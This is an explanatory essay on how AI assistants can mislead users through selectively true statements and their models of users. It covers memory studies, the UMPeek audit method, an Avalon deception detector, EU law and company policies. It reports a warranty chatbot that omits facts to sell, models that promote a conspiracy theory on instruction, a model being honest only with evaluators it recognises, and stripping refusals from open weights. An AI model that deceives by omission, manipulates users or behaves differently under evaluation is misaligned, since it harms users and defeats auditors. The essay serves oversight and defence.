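An AI could use only true statements to promote the theory that governments spray chemicals from airliners to control people. It could say that the US Army sprayed a chemical over American cities in the 1950s to study how particles spread, that some states pay companies to seed clouds, and that the trails behind aircraft can last for hours, while leaving out that the trails are ice. A fact-checker who rates each sentence would find nothing wrong, because the AI deceives through its choice of which facts to include.

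A user model is very useful for choosing what to tell a user and what to leave out. The chatbot that didn't mention a customer's existing warranty cover didn't need to say anything false, so an instruction to be accurate might not have changed its sales pitch.

To catch an assistant that misleads users by leaving out facts, someone has to check what users conclude as well as whether each sentence is true. After conversations about a warranty, for example, researchers could show half the users the most relevant facts the assistant left out, then ask everyone whether they still want the warranty. If many more people in the informed half change their minds, the assistant probably misled them. This test takes more work than fact-checking, and someone has to decide which facts are relevant.

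### Memories that users can see and correct

Limiting what a product stores about users doesn't change its ability to model their knowledge and intentions. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved from 80 users, who had obtained their data under European privacy law and donated it to the researchers.

Users can review, change and delete these memories, but they explicitly requested only 4% of them. ChatGPT saved the rest automatically. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed some. About half of the memories (52%) contained psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure, particularly in big career decisions.

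OpenAI's documentation says that ChatGPT shouldn't store sensitive information unless the user asks, yet 35% of the participants had health information in their ChatGPT memories. That figure is approximate because GPT-4o did the labeling, and it agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on personal data.

The note about fear of failure could help an assistant give gentler career advice, but a similar note about the nervous beginner with the slow program would also help sell her an upgrade. She can delete the note, but only if she thinks to look for it. Most memories (84%) came directly from what the user had said, but a user may still not want them stored.

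Dash and colleagues also built a tool that suggests how to reword a message before it is sent so that it reveals less about the user. By their measure, more than 94% of the reworded messages prevented a sensitive inference, and they kept the original meaning. The tool relies on open models that only loosely imitate ChatGPT's memory. Hiding information can also make the answer less useful. If the beginner's message no longer shows that she started Python a month ago, she will get the one-sentence answer about linear time that she can't use.

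None of these settings lets users see or change the implicit user model that forms during a conversation. Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that lets users see and change part of it, but building one requires access to the language model's internal activity. For most commercial assistants, the company would have to provide the dashboard.

### Auditing a user model from outside

Outsiders may be able to work out what a system has assumed about a user by watching its choices. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for doing this, UMPeek, that needs no access to the agent's memory. For example, UMPeek might ask a user's agent to recommend a restaurant without mentioning diet. If the agent suggests only vegetarian places, UMPeek hypothesizes that the agent's user model includes a vegetarian diet. It repeats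 the request to see whether the choice recurs, then changes the task, perhaps to catering for a meeting, again without mentioning diet. Vegetarian catering supports the hypothesis, and a meat-heavy menu counts against it.

On four sets of test tasks, UMPeek scored 0.62 out of 1 on a measure that combines how many of its claims were right with how much of the user model it found. The best earlier method scored 0.10. Much of the improvement came from choosing each question based on the previous answers. On a smaller set of cases, UMPeek scored 0.65, while a fixed list of about as many questions scored 0.28. The researchers also tested commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, using invented users. In about half of 60 cases, UMPeek identified a fact the service had stored, using at most three requests.

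Li and colleagues rightly present this as an attack on privacy, since any business that deals with someone's agent could try it. An auditor could put the same technique to better use by inventing a customer. She would know everything the customer had told the system, so anything else about the customer that shaped its choices would be something the system had assumed. If the customer had mentioned only her street and the system began to steer her toward expensive loans, the auditor could ask the company why.

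On the smaller set, more than a third of UMPeek's claims about users didn't match the reference information, so she could use a finding as grounds for demanding records, but not as proof. UMPeek also ignores omissions, and the warranty chatbot worked by leaving information out.

Testers could check whether a chatbot is trying to help or to sell by inventing pairs of customers who both ask how to protect a machine. One customer in each pair would mention in passing that the manufacturer already covers hers, and the other wouldn't. A helpful chatbot would tell only the customer who doesn't know about the cover, while a selling one would tell only the customer who does. Enough repeated conversations would therefore show which objective the chatbot was serving, even if its memory file didn't. The main danger is evaluation awareness, because a model that recognized the invented customers might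 be honest only with them.

Companies will want to block such probing to protect users from strangers, but that would also block auditors. Li and colleagues tested three defenses. Adapting to a user reveals something about her, so the strongest defense withheld choices that personalization had changed once they had revealed too much. It lowered the average recovery score to 0.19 but also made the agent less useful, and no setting both prevented recovery and preserved full performance.

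### Training a model to spot deception

Some advocates of user modeling hope it will help people's own assistants recognize swindlers. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, for a version of this task in the game Avalon. Three of the five players are Good and two are secretly Evil. Small teams go on quests, which an Evil member can sabotage anonymously. The players then argue about who was responsible.

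The model played as a Good player. For each other player, it learned to write the case for their being Good, the case for their being Evil, how much it suspected them, and what they believed. For strong suspects, it also wrote what they wanted everyone else to believe. The training data came from 225 games, and other language models wrote the dialogue in nearly all of them.

On 25 new games of the same kind, the best version named both Evil players in 18. Claude Opus 5.5 also named both in 18, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16 and the untrained Qwen in 12. These are too few games to tell whether a gap of two is meaningful, but the small trained model did about as well as Claude and GPT. In 20 games between real people, the same version got the final answer exactly right in 35%, compared with 20% before training. An untrained Qwen with a different prompt got 40%, so the training may not have improved final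 answers in games between real people.

The experiment also doesn't show how much theory of mind contributed, because it included no version that learned to name the Evil players without reasoning about beliefs. Saad and colleagues haven't tested their detector outside the game. It only identifies deceivers, which doesn't establish whether an assistant that spots one would refuse the deal.

A real assistant also faces a harder problem than Avalon, where half of the other players are deceivers. Suppose a detector catches 90% of deceivers and wrongly accuses 10% of honest people. In the game, 90% of its accusations would be right. If only one business in a hundred is dishonest, the figure is about 8%:

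(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.08

An assistant could still respond to such a weak alarm by asking for a receipt or checking with its user, as long as it didn't break off every deal.

Training a model to detect deception might also teach it to deceive. The training never has the model take an Evil player's side, but it does teach the model to work out what a liar wants others to believe. The researchers acknowledge that a model could learn to imitate the deceptive lines in the training material. An easy test would be to have the model play Evil before and after training and count its wins.

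### Laws and company rules

Rules can limit the aims that a company or its model may pursue. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" and materially distort someone's behavior by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. This ban applies only if the system causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A second ban covers systems that distort behavior by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

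The wording covers a system's effect as well as its objective, which matters for assistants that learn from ratings to exploit users. But a useless warranty may not count as significant harm, and the list of vulnerabilities doesn't include fear of looking incompetent in front of a new manager. A regulator would also have to show that the system changed the customer's decision, which is difficult when the evidence is something the chatbot left out.

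The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that providers of the most powerful models should assess and reduce. Signing the code is voluntary. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, with a threshold for models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks under its Preparedness Framework and left it to its usage policies and its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave.

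The Model Spec comes closer to addressing selective truth than the accuracy instruction does. Its February 2025 version forbids an assistant from steering users toward an agenda of its own, and counts hiding relevant facts and emphasizing facts selectively as steering. It also restricts how an assistant can use its model of a user, by forbidding political messages that exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group while still allowing general political persuasion.

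Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude shouldn't influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses, and that businesses building on Claude can't order it to manipulate users against those users' interests. It treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign of manipulation, and the upgrade pitch would be an example. But such documents only describe what a company wants from its models. Claude Opus 4.6, released soon afterwards, still tried to promote the conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations in which Costello and colleagues told it to.

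### The same model in other hands

Many of these safeguards are built into individual products, not the underlying model, so a shop can build a sales chatbot on the same model as an AI tutor and leave out the tutor's honest, editable student profiles.

Releasing a model's weights also weakens the safeguards inside it. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) reports that disabling models' safety mechanisms changed their scores on two theory-of-mind tests by −1.4 and +0.2 percentage points, neither distinguishable from zero. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) also treats safety mechanisms and theory of mind as separable. Someone who downloads a model can therefore remove its refusals and keep its ability to infer what people know and intend. Keeping the weights private doesn't fully prevent this.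 OpenAI never released GPT-4o's weights, but the first conspiracy experiment still used a version without safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it acts on | Same model in another product | Weights that anyone can download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing theory of mind | Ability | Would carry over, if anyone could do it | Would last until someone trained it back in |
| Instruction to be accurate | Output | Only if the new product includes it | Anyone can delete it |
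| Trained refusal to mislead | Output and objective | Mostly carries over | Further training can remove it |
| Memory limits and editable profiles | Information and the user's control | The new product needs its own | Optional |
| Outside audits | Evidence about the user model | Auditors must test each product | Work on any service they can reach |
| A detector on the user's side | Ability, used in defense | Unaffected | Unaffected |
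| Law | The conduct of companies | Still applies | Still applies, if someone can find the operator |

The last three are the most robust because they don't depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the model, but they also have the least evidence behind them. Nobody has used UMPeek for a public audit, and the deception detector has been tested only on a board game. Audits and laws can reach a shop that sells warranties to thousands of people, because an auditor can pose as a customer and a regulator knows whom to fine. They are much less effective against a swindler who runs a downloaded model on his own computer and writes to one victim at a time. The victim's own assistant may be the only other system that sees the conversation.
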